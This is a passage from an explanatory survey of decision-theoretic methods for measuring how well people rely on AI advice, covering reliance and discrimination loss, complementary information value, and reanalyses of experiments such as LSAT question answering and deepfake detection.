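The four kinds of night are equally common, so the prior chance of freezing is 7.96%. An ideal agent without a display never salts and averages −7.96 points, which is the no-information baseline. An ideal agent who sees the standard deviation salts on the two riskier kinds of night and averages −5.69, which is the rational benchmark. Displaying the standard deviation is therefore worth 2.27 points. A display that gives only the expected low is worth nothing, since the expected low never changes.

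Wu and colleagues measure everything else against the value of information, which is 2.27 points. A group that averages −6.8, for example, has captured about half of it. A group that averages less than −7.96 may have learned nothing from the display, because an agent who never looked at it would have done better. Random guessing would be a weaker baseline, since people could beat it without looking at the display.

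The same calculation can show that an incentive is weak. If participants receive $1 per night, less a cent for each point lost, the ideal agent expects to earn 92 cents without the display and 94.3 cents with it, and few people would study a chart for an extra 2.3 cents.

Without a baseline, results can look better than they are. In a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people saw predictions of when a bus would arrive and chose when to go to the stop. With one display, a plot of 50 dots, half the decisions earned more than 95% of the optimal payoff, and about 80% earned more than 90%. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who never looked at a display and went to the stop at the same well-chosen time on every trial would earn 90% to 96% of the optimal payoff, depending on which of three payoff schemes applied.

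### Separating what people learned from how they used it

A low score can mean that people learned little from a display, or that they learned something and used it badly. To separate these, Wu and colleagues calculate a *calibrated behavioural score*. They take all the trials on which participants gave a particular response, find how often each state occurred on those trials, and let an ideal agent choose the best action for those frequencies. This agent sees the participant's response but not the display. If $a$ is the response and $S$ the payoff function, its expected score is

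$$R_B=\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[S(a',\theta)\mid a]\Big]$$

Suppose a participant in the salting task always reports each night's chance of freezing as three times the true figure. If she acts on these reports, she salts on all but the safest nights and averages −6.87. But her reports distinguish the four kinds of night perfectly, so an agent who knew her habit could use them to reach the benchmark of −5.69. She loses 52% of the display's value, entirely because she misuses what she saw.

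Wu and colleagues call the gap between the benchmark and the calibrated score *belief loss* and the gap between the calibrated score and the actual score *optimisation loss*. Their optimisation loss is broader than the one in Hullman and colleagues' list of four losses because it includes mistakes in updating beliefs.

Wu and colleagues applied this analysis to an experiment in which Kale and colleagues (2021) asked people whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game. Charts showed how the team might score with and without the player. People's decisions scored close to the benchmark. They also estimated the probability that the team would score higher with the player than without. When Wu and colleagues converted these estimates into decisions, the scores were much poorer and nearer the baseline, but calibration raised them considerably. People seem to have read the charts reasonably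 well but struggled to express what they had learned as that probability. They were not paid for the estimates, and the decision did not directly depend on that probability.

The calibrated score has a serious limit when people choose between only two actions. If they score above the baseline, calibration can't improve their score, so the measured optimisation loss is zero whatever they believed. Researchers need probability reports or a finer set of actions to detect this loss. Studies of algorithmic advice often collect only yes-or-no answers, so they need another way to divide up the loss.

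### Why "follow the AI when it is right" is a poor definition

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a rational benchmark in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They begin with the usual definition of appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Even an ideal agent can fail to do this, as the flight example showed.

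Guo and colleagues add that the usual definition can lead researchers to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have done better by following the AI every time, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But when researchers sort the errors by this definition, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people relied on the AI too much.

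The definition also treats all errors alike. Accepting a wrong recommendation is a small misjudgement if the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right, and a large one if the person was much more likely to be right, but the definition counts each as one case of over-reliance.

To replace it, Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the AI's and the human's. The human recommendation is the answer the person would give before seeing the AI's, and the person who makes the final choice may be the same one who gave it. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the final decision-maker takes the AI's answer:

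$$\gamma=\Pr[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}]$$

Cases of agreement are excluded because they don't show which recommendation the person followed. Even someone who ignored the AI would often give the same answer as the AI.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose that a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases of a yes/no task, so that exactly one of them is right each time. The cases come in two types that an ideal agent can tell apart:

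| | Cases | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Type B | 40 | 12 | 28 |

Always following the AI gives 66 correct answers and always following the human gives 34, so the *better-of-two baseline* is 66. The ideal agent follows the AI on type A and the human on type B, and gets 54 + 28 = 82. This is 16 more than the baseline, a possible gain that Guo and colleagues call the value of rational complementation. They call the ideal agent's reliance level, here 60%, the appropriate level.

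A participant now follows the AI in 56 of the type-A cases and 14 of the type-B cases. On average this gives 50.8 correct answers on type A and 22.4 on type B, or 73.2 in total. She gets more right than either the AI or the human working alone, but falls 8.8 correct answers short of the benchmark.

Her reliance level is 70%. The best anyone can do at that level is to follow the AI in all 60 type-A cases and in only 10 type-B cases, for 78 correct answers. With $R$ for the benchmark, $R_\varnothing$ for the better-of-two baseline, $R^m$ for the best score at the participant's reliance level and $B$ for her actual score, the two losses are

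$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing}=\frac{82-78}{16}=25\%$$

$$\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}=\frac{78-73.2}{16}=30\%$$

*Reliance loss* is the share of the possible gain lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases. She captures the remaining 45%.

The two figures reflect two kinds of error. She follows the AI in 10 cases too many, all of type B, where the human is right 70% of the time and the AI 30%, so each case reduces her correct answers by 0.4 on average. She also rejects the AI in four type-A cases where she should accept it, and accepts it in another four type-B cases where she should reject it. Each pair of these errors, one of each type, loses her 1.2 correct answers on average.

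The same decisions would score quite differently on the older measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two of them. Relative AI-reliance is the share of cases in which someone who starts out wrong switches to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is the share in which someone who starts out right resists wrong advice. The target for both is 100%. In this example the ideal agent reaches only 82% on each, because it accepts six wrong recommendations of type A and rejects 12 correct ones of type B. The participant gets 55% on self-reliance but 83% on AI-reliance, slightly above the ideal agent's 82%.

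Guo and colleagues measure lost payoff rather than distance from the appropriate reliance level, because that distance can mislead. If neither the AI nor the human knows anything about the answer, every reliance level gives the same payoff, so a person far from the ideal agent's level loses nothing.

But the appropriate level is appropriate only for someone who can tell the cases apart. A person who can't, and who follows the AI at random, would have these results:

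| Reliance level | Correct answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53.2 | 0% | 180% |
| 80% | 59.6 | 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 66.0 | 100% | 0% |

This person should follow the AI every time. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, doing so is over-reliance, and the reliance loss is as large as the whole possible gain. But if a trainer persuaded the person to follow the AI only 60% of the time, they would get about 13 fewer answers right. Discrimination loss falls from 180% at the top of the table to zero at the bottom, although the person's ability to tell the cases apart never changes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one loss will probably affect the other. The two figures describe how the payoff was lost, but don't by themselves show what to change.

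### Estimating the benchmark

In the example, the ideal agent knows how often the AI is right on each type of case. A researcher has to estimate this from data, and the estimate can be far off. Guo and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which 200 people each judge whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, giving 4,000 observations. The better-of-two baseline is easy to estimate because it is the higher of two averages. The benchmark requires the chance that each recommendation is right given everything on the screen, and the researcher may see each combination of profile and recommendations only once.

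One method treats the observed data as the complete truth. If a defendant's profile occurs only once and the AI was right about that defendant, the simulated agent acts as if the AI is always right for that profile. The result overfits the data and is an upper bound on the benchmark. For the 100 disagreements, this method would give the ideal agent 100 correct answers instead of 82.

The other method uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort similar cases into a limited number of groups, and lets the agent see only the group. This agent has less information than one who sees each case in full, so its score is a lower bound. If the groups are too fine, however, the estimate overfits again. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues use cross-validation, forming the groups on part of the data and testing the resulting payoff on the rest. The estimate for the 100 disagreements would be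 66 with a single group containing both types, and 82 with two well-chosen groups.

They estimate the best score at a given reliance level separately for each participant. The simulated agent ranks that participant's cases by how much better the AI's answer is than the human's, then accepts the AI's answer in the top-ranked cases, as many times as the participant did. They measure uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats all these calculations on many random resamples of the observations.

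The choice of method affects the split between the two losses as well as their total. If an analyst applied the overfitted bound to the 100 disagreements, the possible gain would be 34, and the best score at 70% reliance would be 96. Reliance loss would be 12% and discrimination loss 67%, instead of 25% and 30%. Discrimination loss would be higher because the overfitted bound compares people with an agent who already knows the outcomes and can therefore tell cases apart perfectly.

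### Three experiments analysed again

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments using the overfitted bound, then checked their conclusions with the clustered one.

In a 2019 experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants received various kinds of help from an AI, and a prediction with a statement of the AI's accuracy helped most. Guo and colleagues found that participants in every condition with explanations would have done better by always following the AI. Even the ideal agent gained very little from the human answers, so participants could hardly have outperformed the AI. This made the experiment badly suited to studying complementary performance, in which a person with an AI does better than either alone.

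They also found that participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the important words, and a similar reliance loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people work out when to follow the AI. This is possible, but the figure is the same for every review. The participants who saw it also followed the AI most often, and as the table of random followers shows, following more often can reduce discrimination loss without better judgement.

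Bansal and colleagues (2021) used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. In every condition, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

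The reanalysis confirms that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal agent would have, but this reduced their performance very little. They captured only a small part of the possible gain, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that designers should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to raise or lower their general trust in it.

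This is the most useful of the three findings because it suggests a different remedy from the one the original experimenters had in mind. The overfitted bound exaggerates discrimination loss, but this was also the main loss in the clustered estimates, so the ranking seems fairly reliable. The size of the loss is less certain. The text of an LSAT question determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner would solve it without the AI. Some of the measured loss may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions more than a failure to judge the AI.

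In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted re-arrest. Some saw the AI's assessment from the start, while others first gave their own and then revised it. The original analysis found no clear difference between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that the better-of-two baseline was slightly higher for participants who saw the AI's assessment immediately, so with similar scores they did slightly worse relative to what was possible. Participants who judged first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the right amount without helping them tell which advice to take.

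### Accuracy at a given level of adherence

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make a similar distinction with much less data. They need only the AI's accuracy $q$ on a yes/no task, the share $A$ of all its recommendations that people follow, and the accuracy of the final decisions. Arithmetic then limits the final accuracy to the range

$$|A+q-1|\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;1-|A-q|$$

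If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, the final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if the person rejects only wrong recommendations, and 40% if they reject only correct ones. Someone who follows 70% of the recommendations at random can expect 58%. Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance by where a person's accuracy falls in this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

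A person who frequently overrides a good AI can't improve on its accuracy, however well they choose when to override it. To do better than an AI that is right 90% of the time, they must follow it in more than 80% of cases. In general, $A$, the share of cases in which the person follows the AI, must exceed $2q-1$, where $q$ is the AI's accuracy.

People can also beat an AI by luck. If an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows 7 of its recommendations chosen at random, the person has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. If the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases and the person follows 95 of its recommendations at random, the chance is 31%. Complementary performance reported in a small experiment may therefore be due to chance.

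Schoeffer and colleagues treat an adherence level equal to the AI's accuracy as optimal and call anything above it over-reliance. That level is right only for someone who knows which recommendations are wrong, so their standard has a milder form of the flaw in "follow the AI when it is right". In the 100 disagreements, the AI is right 66% of the time, so their optimum would be 66%. The ideal agent, who sees only the type of case, follows the AI 60% of the time and would count as under-relying.

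Their examples show why adherence is a poor target. In a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer and other colleagues, the AI was right 57.1% of the time and people without explanations followed it 59.6% of the time. Explanations that highlighted gendered features lowered adherence to 56.5%, closer to the supposed optimum, but the accuracy of final decisions fell from 59.5% to 58.0%. In a 2022 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice also came closer to the optimum but made less accurate decisions. This fits the reanalysis of Fogliato's data, where answering first improved how much people relied on the AI but not their choice of cases in which to rely on it.

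Schoeffer and colleagues' method has two practical advantages. It works when people see the advice from the start and never record their own answer, which they argue is common outside the laboratory. It can also identify poor discrimination from published averages. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants with static explanations followed about 86% of the recommendations. Correct overrides made up 4.1% of all their decisions and wrong overrides made up 10.0%, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

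### Experiments with newer systems

The reanalysed experiments are several years old, and the AI systems in them were much weaker than current ones. Recent experiments mostly report how often people follow right and wrong advice, which is enough to check roughly whether the problem is still telling the two apart.

The clearest figures come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall recommendation, and others also saw separate advice for each type of input and an explanation in words. The extra material raised the accuracy of final decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. But people followed wrong advice more often as well as right advice:

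| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The gap between the first two rows measures how well people told good advice from bad, and it hardly changed (11.6 percentage points against 12.8). People became more accurate mainly by following the AI more. With the extra material, they followed it in about 74% of cases, almost exactly the level Schoeffer and colleagues would call optimal. They were still eight points less accurate than if they had always followed it.

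People were also poor at discriminating between right and wrong suggestions where the AI was weak. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that passes questions to people when the model has low confidence in its answer. The model got 46 of 122 such test questions right. People who saw its two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Assuming each question was answered equally often, more than half of the suggestions they adopted were wrong. Poor discrimination does the most harm on these questions because they are the ones the system passes to people.

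*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers a possible reason. In a question-answering contest, the best signs that an AI's answer was correct were coherent reasoning and an explanation that showed an understanding of the question. People relied more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt another AI's correct advice in 64.5% of cases.

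More explanation doesn't reliably help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) gave people a language model's analysis of the features behind a recommendation and found no significant change in the accuracy of their decisions or in how they relied on the AI.

Some newer systems produce complementary performance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court can rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement, yet reviewers who used it generally did better than the assistant alone. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them. So people can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are, but they need to have, or be able to find, information that the AI lacks or has misused. Reviewers may be able to find such information in the case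 documents.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) simulates rational and behavioural decision-makers and compares their decisions. Both read texts that contained the same information but came from different models. Their decisions differed noticeably when the texts came from smaller models, but not significantly when they came from larger ones. The comparison is only loosely related to Wu and colleagues' benchmark, because the simulated "rational" readers were overconfident in 47% of cases and so don't give an upper bound on what people could achieve.

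### What the meta-analyses measure

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers across the whole field of generative AI and extract their results. The October 2026 version covers 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation (0.53). However, in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

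The same three researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. In those experiments, people working with AI fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the earlier analysis found losses in decision tasks, gains in content creation, and no overall effect among the experiments from 2022 and 2023. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

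The new analysis finds a larger shortfall, but the two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments and the results within each vary greatly, so the difference doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the new analysis compare a human-AI combination with the better of the human alone and the AI alone, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that their checks on the AI agents' work were small.

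In Guo and colleagues' terms, these averages compare people's scores with the better-of-two baseline, not with the rational benchmark. A negative result can come from an experiment like Lai and Tan's, where the AI was so much better than people that almost any override did harm, or from one where people could have contributed a lot but didn't. Because the meta-analyses can't separate these cases, they are only weak evidence about how much better people could do, though they are good evidence that adding a person to a strong AI often lowers performance. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI combination, because using the higher of two noisy averages as the baseline tends to set it too high.

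Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The finding was exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments. If it holds, it favours an arrangement that Guo and colleagues' framework doesn't cover, because nobody chooses between two complete answers when the work is divided.

### Beyond a choice between two answers

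Guo and colleagues' benchmark is an upper limit only for people who choose one of the two recommendations. On a multiple-choice question, someone might compare the AI's answer with their own, see that both are wrong, and pick a third. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats such answers as a natural result of people and AI exchanging information.

Even on a yes/no task, the best answer can be one that neither the person nor the AI recommended. Suppose that one flight in twenty is late, and that a traveller and an AI are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both predict a delay, the chance that the flight is late is 46%. An ideal agent who wants to be right as often as possible therefore answers "on time", but an agent who must adopt one of the two recommendations can't give that answer.

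The restriction matters most when answers lie on a continuous scale. If a doctor puts the chance of readmission at 20% and an AI puts it at 40%, a sensible final answer may be 30%. If their errors are independent and of the same typical size, averaging the two answers halves the expected squared error, while picking one at random doesn't reduce it. But the definition of the reliance level doesn't count a doctor who moves to 30% as having followed the AI. Guo and colleagues say their framework may not suit continuous answers, but one of the two tasks they reanalysed from Fogliato's experiment asked for a probability between 0 and 100%. Their conclusions about that task deserve less confidence than those about the yes/no decisions.

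Language models create a similar difficulty because people can accept part of a long answer and rewrite the rest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that the few studies of reliance on language models had mostly asked people to judge statements true or false, which lets researchers treat reliance as either accepting or rejecting advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) avoids the restriction to two answers by measuring the value of the information that each signal adds to people's decisions.

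The human recommendation can also be hard to observe. If people see the AI's advice from the start, researchers don't know what they would have answered alone, so Guo and colleagues have to treat the human recommendation as a draw from the answers people give to the same case. The simulated agent then chooses between the AI's answer and a typical person's, not the participant's own opinion, which was the real alternative to the AI. Asking participants for an answer first records that opinion but may also change their final decision, because people can become attached to what they have just said.

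Discrimination loss combines the effects of misjudging how likely the AI is to be right about a case and misjudging one's own chance of being right. Guo and colleagues point out that these mistakes call for different help, such as better information about the AI's accuracy for the first and about people's usual performance on the task for the second. Their measure gives only the combined loss, so it can't be used to work out how much each mistake contributes.

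## How much advice adds to what a person already knows

Advice can be accurate and still be worth little to a particular person, because it may repeat what she already knows. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, 50 of them ill. She recognises 30 of the ill patients and misses the other 20, who have an unusual form of the disease. She never mistakes a healthy patient for an ill one, so she is right about 80 patients. Her hospital can give her one of two AI systems, neither of which ever flags a healthy patient:

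| | Common form found | Unusual form found | AI alone is right about | Doctor and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 30 of 30 | 5 of 20 | 85 | 85 |
| Specialist | 0 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 70 | 100 |

The last column shows the score of an ideal agent who sees both opinions and diagnoses illness if either the doctor or the AI does. The specialist is less accurate than both the generalist and the doctor, but it adds 20 correct diagnoses to the doctor's, while the generalist adds five.

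Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make the same point about benchmarks that test an AI alone in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A new model may score higher because it has improved at things its users already do well, in which case it will help them little more than the old one did.

### What the advice adds

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, provides a measure that takes the user into account. Write $R(S)$ for the expected payoff of an ideal agent who sees the signal $S$. If $D$ stands for a person's decisions and $V$ for a new signal, the *complementary information value* of $V$ is

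$$R(D\cup V)-R(D)$$

If each correct diagnosis earns one point, the doctor's decisions alone are worth 80 points to the ideal agent. Adding the specialist raises this to 100, so the specialist's complementary value is 20 points.

$R(D)$ is the same quantity as Wu and colleagues' calibrated behavioural score, so it may be higher than what the person earned. For the participant in the salting task who tripled every chance of freezing, $R(D)$ already equals the benchmark, so the display has no complementary value for her. She needs help using what she saw, which more information wouldn't provide.

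The same comparison can measure what a person adds to an AI. The doctor adds 30 correct diagnoses to the specialist's and none to the generalist's, so a hospital that bought the generalist would gain nothing on these cases by also asking the doctor.

Amin and colleagues define a parallel quantity. They write $v(S)$ for the amount by which a signal reduces an ideal agent's expected loss, $H$ for everything the human knows, and $A$ for the AI's signal. The marginal value of the AI is then

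$$v(A\mid H)=v(A,H)-v(H)$$

This quantity has the same form, but it starts from the person's knowledge instead of her decisions. Knowledge is the better starting point in theory, but an analyst can usually observe only her decisions. Both quantities are upper limits on what the advice can contribute, and a person will gain less if she double-counts evidence that she and the AI both have.

### Substitutes and complements

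*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives two examples that show the extremes of how much advice can add to what a person already knows. In both, a person guesses the answer to a yes/no question, where both answers are equally likely, and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A guess without information therefore earns 1/2 on average.

In one case, the person and the AI each have a signal that reveals the correct answer. Either signal alone raises the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. The AI in this case copies the human, so its marginal value is zero even though it is always right.

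In the other case, the answer is "yes" if two fair coins land differently (the exclusive-or of the two coins). The person sees one coin and the AI sees the other. Seeing only one coin leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so each signal is worth nothing alone, but the two together determine the answer. Tested alone, the AI would do no better than guessing, though its signal is worth 1/2 to a person who has seen the other coin.

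Signals are *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who has the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. In Chen and Waggoner's example of predicting rain, a barometer and a look at the sky are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither alone shows whether they are.

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of $v(A\mid H)$ to $v(A)$ can be any number from zero upwards. To get ratios below 1, they consider a human who sometimes already has the AI's signal and otherwise has no information. If she has it 70% of the time, the AI keeps 30% of its value. To get ratios above 1, they consider an error that sometimes reverses the AI's answer, and a human who can see when this happens. Her observation alone gives her no information about the state, but it lets her correct the AI. A technician who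 knows when a sensor is faulty is in a similar position.

Their medical example needs no such special arrangement. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. Among a million people, the doctor flags about 10,700, of whom 700 are ill, so a flag from her alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, and so does a flag from the AI alone. About 590 people are flagged by both, and 490 of them are ill, so two flags mean an 83.1% chance. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 50%, neither opinion alone would change any decision, but the two together identify about half of all cases.

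Different payoffs can turn the same two opinions into substitutes. Suppose missing an ill person does 99 times as much harm as treating a healthy one. Treatment is then worthwhile when the chance of illness exceeds 1%, and a single flag is enough to justify it. If one unnecessary treatment counts as one unit of harm, either opinion alone prevents 59,310 units per million people, and adding the other prevents only 10,900 more.

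For this reason Chen and Waggoner define substitutes and complements relative to a particular decision. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) used a stricter definition, which requires the relationship to hold in every decision. Chen and Waggoner asked whether any nontrivial signals are substitutes in that strict sense, and their answers were largely negative.

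Testing signals one at a time can miss complements. It would discard both coins, for example. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest crediting each signal with its Shapley value, a game-theory measure that averages what the signal adds to every possible combination of the others. Each coin would get 1/4, half the pair's value. Guo and colleagues report no clear case of complementary signals in the human-AI tasks they examined.

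### Estimating the value from data

Guo and colleagues' algorithm estimates complementary value from a set of past cases, each with a signal, a person's decision and the actual outcome:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the decision and the signal together.
2. Fit another model that predicts the outcome from the decision alone.
3. For each case, take the probability from each model and find the action with the highest expected payoff under it.
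4. Score both actions against what actually happened, and subtract the score of the action based on the decision alone.
5. Average these differences over all cases.

The model given only the doctor's decisions estimates a 20 in 70 chance of illness, or 29%, for each patient she calls healthy, so its best guess for all 70 is still "healthy". The model also given the specialist's flags estimates a 100% chance for 20 of them and 0% for the rest. The two models' best guesses differ only for those 20 patients, and the average difference is 0.2 per patient.

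(The paper's formula for the posterior contains a slip. It divides by the probability of the state instead of the probability of the signal, which in the original umbrella example would put the chance of rain after a rain forecast at 80% instead of 63%. The algorithm isn't affected, because it learns the posterior from data.)

The accuracy of the result depends on the fitted models. An overfitted model makes a signal look too valuable, so Guo and colleagues call for cross-validation here, as they did for the rational benchmark. A model that is too simple makes the signal look less valuable than it is, because it misses information the signal contains.

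The models also need to be well calibrated, since the simulated agent treats their output as true probabilities. If events to which a model assigns a 40% probability happen only 20% of the time, the agent will often choose the wrong action. Guo and colleagues prove that the payoff lost to miscalibration is at most twice the model's average calibration error multiplied by the range of possible payoffs.

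This guarantee doesn't cover information that the model failed to capture, because the theorem compares the agent's decisions only with the best that could be made by relabelling those same decisions. For example, a model that gave every patient the same probability, equal to the overall rate of illness, would be perfectly calibrated but would assign no value to any signal.

The choice of model makes a practical difference too. Guo and colleagues estimated the total value of the information in a chest X-ray task with three kinds of model, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1:

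| Model | Average score | Calibration error | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.841 | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.036 | 0.076 |

The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest. Guo and colleagues favour the boosted trees because they were the best calibrated, but even for them the theorem allows an error of 0.052, about half the estimate. Oddly, the neural network also has the best score but the lowest estimated value. All three estimates should subtract the same no-information baseline, so a better score should mean a higher value, and Guo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Small differences between such estimates deserve little weight.

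### Do decisions reveal what people know?

Using decisions as a record of knowledge assumes that if people use a piece of information, their decisions should eventually vary with it. If a signal adds nothing to someone's decisions, either it is irrelevant to the outcome or the person has already used it or something equivalent. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) states this idea in an earlier version of the framework.

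The idea works less well when the record is coarse. Suppose a doctor examines patients and estimates their chance of illness at 10%, 40%, 60% or 90%, each equally often, and these estimates are accurate. The hospital records only whether she said "ill" or "healthy", and she is right 75% of the time.

She now gets advice from an AI that is right about 70% of ill patients and 70% of healthy ones, with errors independent of hers. She should keep her own answer when she puts the chance of illness at 90% or 10%, but follow the AI when she puts it at 60% or 40%, because the AI is then more likely to be right than she is. This raises her accuracy from 75% to 80%. But an analyst who sees only her recorded decisions gives each one a 75% chance of being right. Contrary advice lowers that to 56%, so her decision is still more likely right than wrong, and the analyst concludes that the AI adds nothing.

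A coarse record of a person's beliefs can also make advice look more valuable than it is. Suppose an AI merely repeats a doctor's own probabilities, but the analyst records only "ill" whether the doctor's probability of illness was 60% or 90%. The AI's output distinguishes the two cases, which lowers the ideal agent's average squared error (the Brier score) from 0.1875 to 0.165. The analyst therefore credits the AI with information the doctor already had.

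Asking people for probabilities instead of yes/no answers removes much of this problem, but pooling many people's answers creates another. One person may say "70%" about videos that are fake half the time, and another may say it about videos that are fake 90% of the time. An agent who doesn't know which person is speaking learns less from "70%" than an agent who does, so the pooled answers understate what people know.

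Even with these limits, people's decisions can stand in for private information that the analyst can't otherwise observe. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues give the ideal agent people's decisions first, then measure how much other information raises its expected payoff. The features of each case added about 0.12, while explanations of the model's output, without the features, added little. Adding the decisions to the explanations also raised the payoff, which suggests that people knew things the explanations didn't convey.

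### Deepfake videos

The most detailed application uses data from *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), by Groh, Epstein, Firestone and Picard. Participants watched a video and gave the probability that it was a deepfake, a video manipulated by AI. They then saw a computer vision model's prediction and could revise their answer. People who had seen the prediction did better than either people or the model alone on accuracy, the usual measure. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) gives the accuracy as 66% for people alone, 65% for the model and 73% for people who had seen its prediction.

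Guo and colleagues analysed these answers with the Brier score, along with seven features that Groh and colleagues had labelled by hand for each video. (They give the number of participants as 5,524, but *Diverse Misinformation* gives 9,492 for the study with AI assistance. The two figures add up to the 15,016 people in Groh and colleagues' two studies, so 5,524 is probably the size of the other one.) The total available information is what an ideal agent could get from the features and all three sets of answers together. The answers captured these shares of its value:

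| Source of the answers | Share of total information value |
|---|---|
| People alone | about 15% |
| People who had seen the AI's prediction | about 30% |
| AI alone | about 65% |

The gap between people and the AI is surprising because they were about equally accurate. The AI's scores may have contained more information than its 65% accuracy suggests, since accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off each prediction falls. For example, a model that gave every fake video a 40% chance of being fake and every genuine one a 10% chance would classify them all as genuine at a cut-off of 50%, but an ideal agent would still identify every video correctly from its score.

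The gap may also be partly an artefact of how it was estimated. The model gave each video a single score, while many people judged the same video. If there were few enough videos, the agent could identify each video by its score, which would make the estimate for the AI too high. Pooling the answers of thousands of people may have made the estimate for humans too low.

Assisted people achieved complementary performance, but their answers contained less than half the information in the predictions they had seen. Guo and colleagues conclude that people were relying on the predictions without processing the information in them. This can't be literally true, because people who copied the predictions would have had answers worth 65% of the total. They must have discounted the predictions, or followed them in some cases and not in others, in a way that lost much of the information.

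The seven features were graininess, blurriness, darkness, a flickering face, two people in the shot, a floating distraction, and a person with dark skin. Knowing whether a face flickered added more to people's answers than to the AI's predictions, which already captured most of that information. Knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than to people's answers. Seeing the AI's predictions slightly improved people's use of flickering, but made little difference to what the other features could add to their answers.

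The earlier *Unexploited Information Value* analysis, which used Shapley values, found the same contrast. Of all seven features, a flickering face added the most to unaided people's answers and the least to the AI's. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations could direct people's attention to such features, which the AI uses well and people don't.

These results don't show which features people looked at. A feature adds little to people's answers if the answers already vary with it in the right way, which could happen because people noticed something else that tends to accompany it. The link between skin colour and fakery is presumably specific to this collection of videos, and Guo and colleagues warn against drawing causal or demographic conclusions from the skin colour label.

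### Chest X-rays

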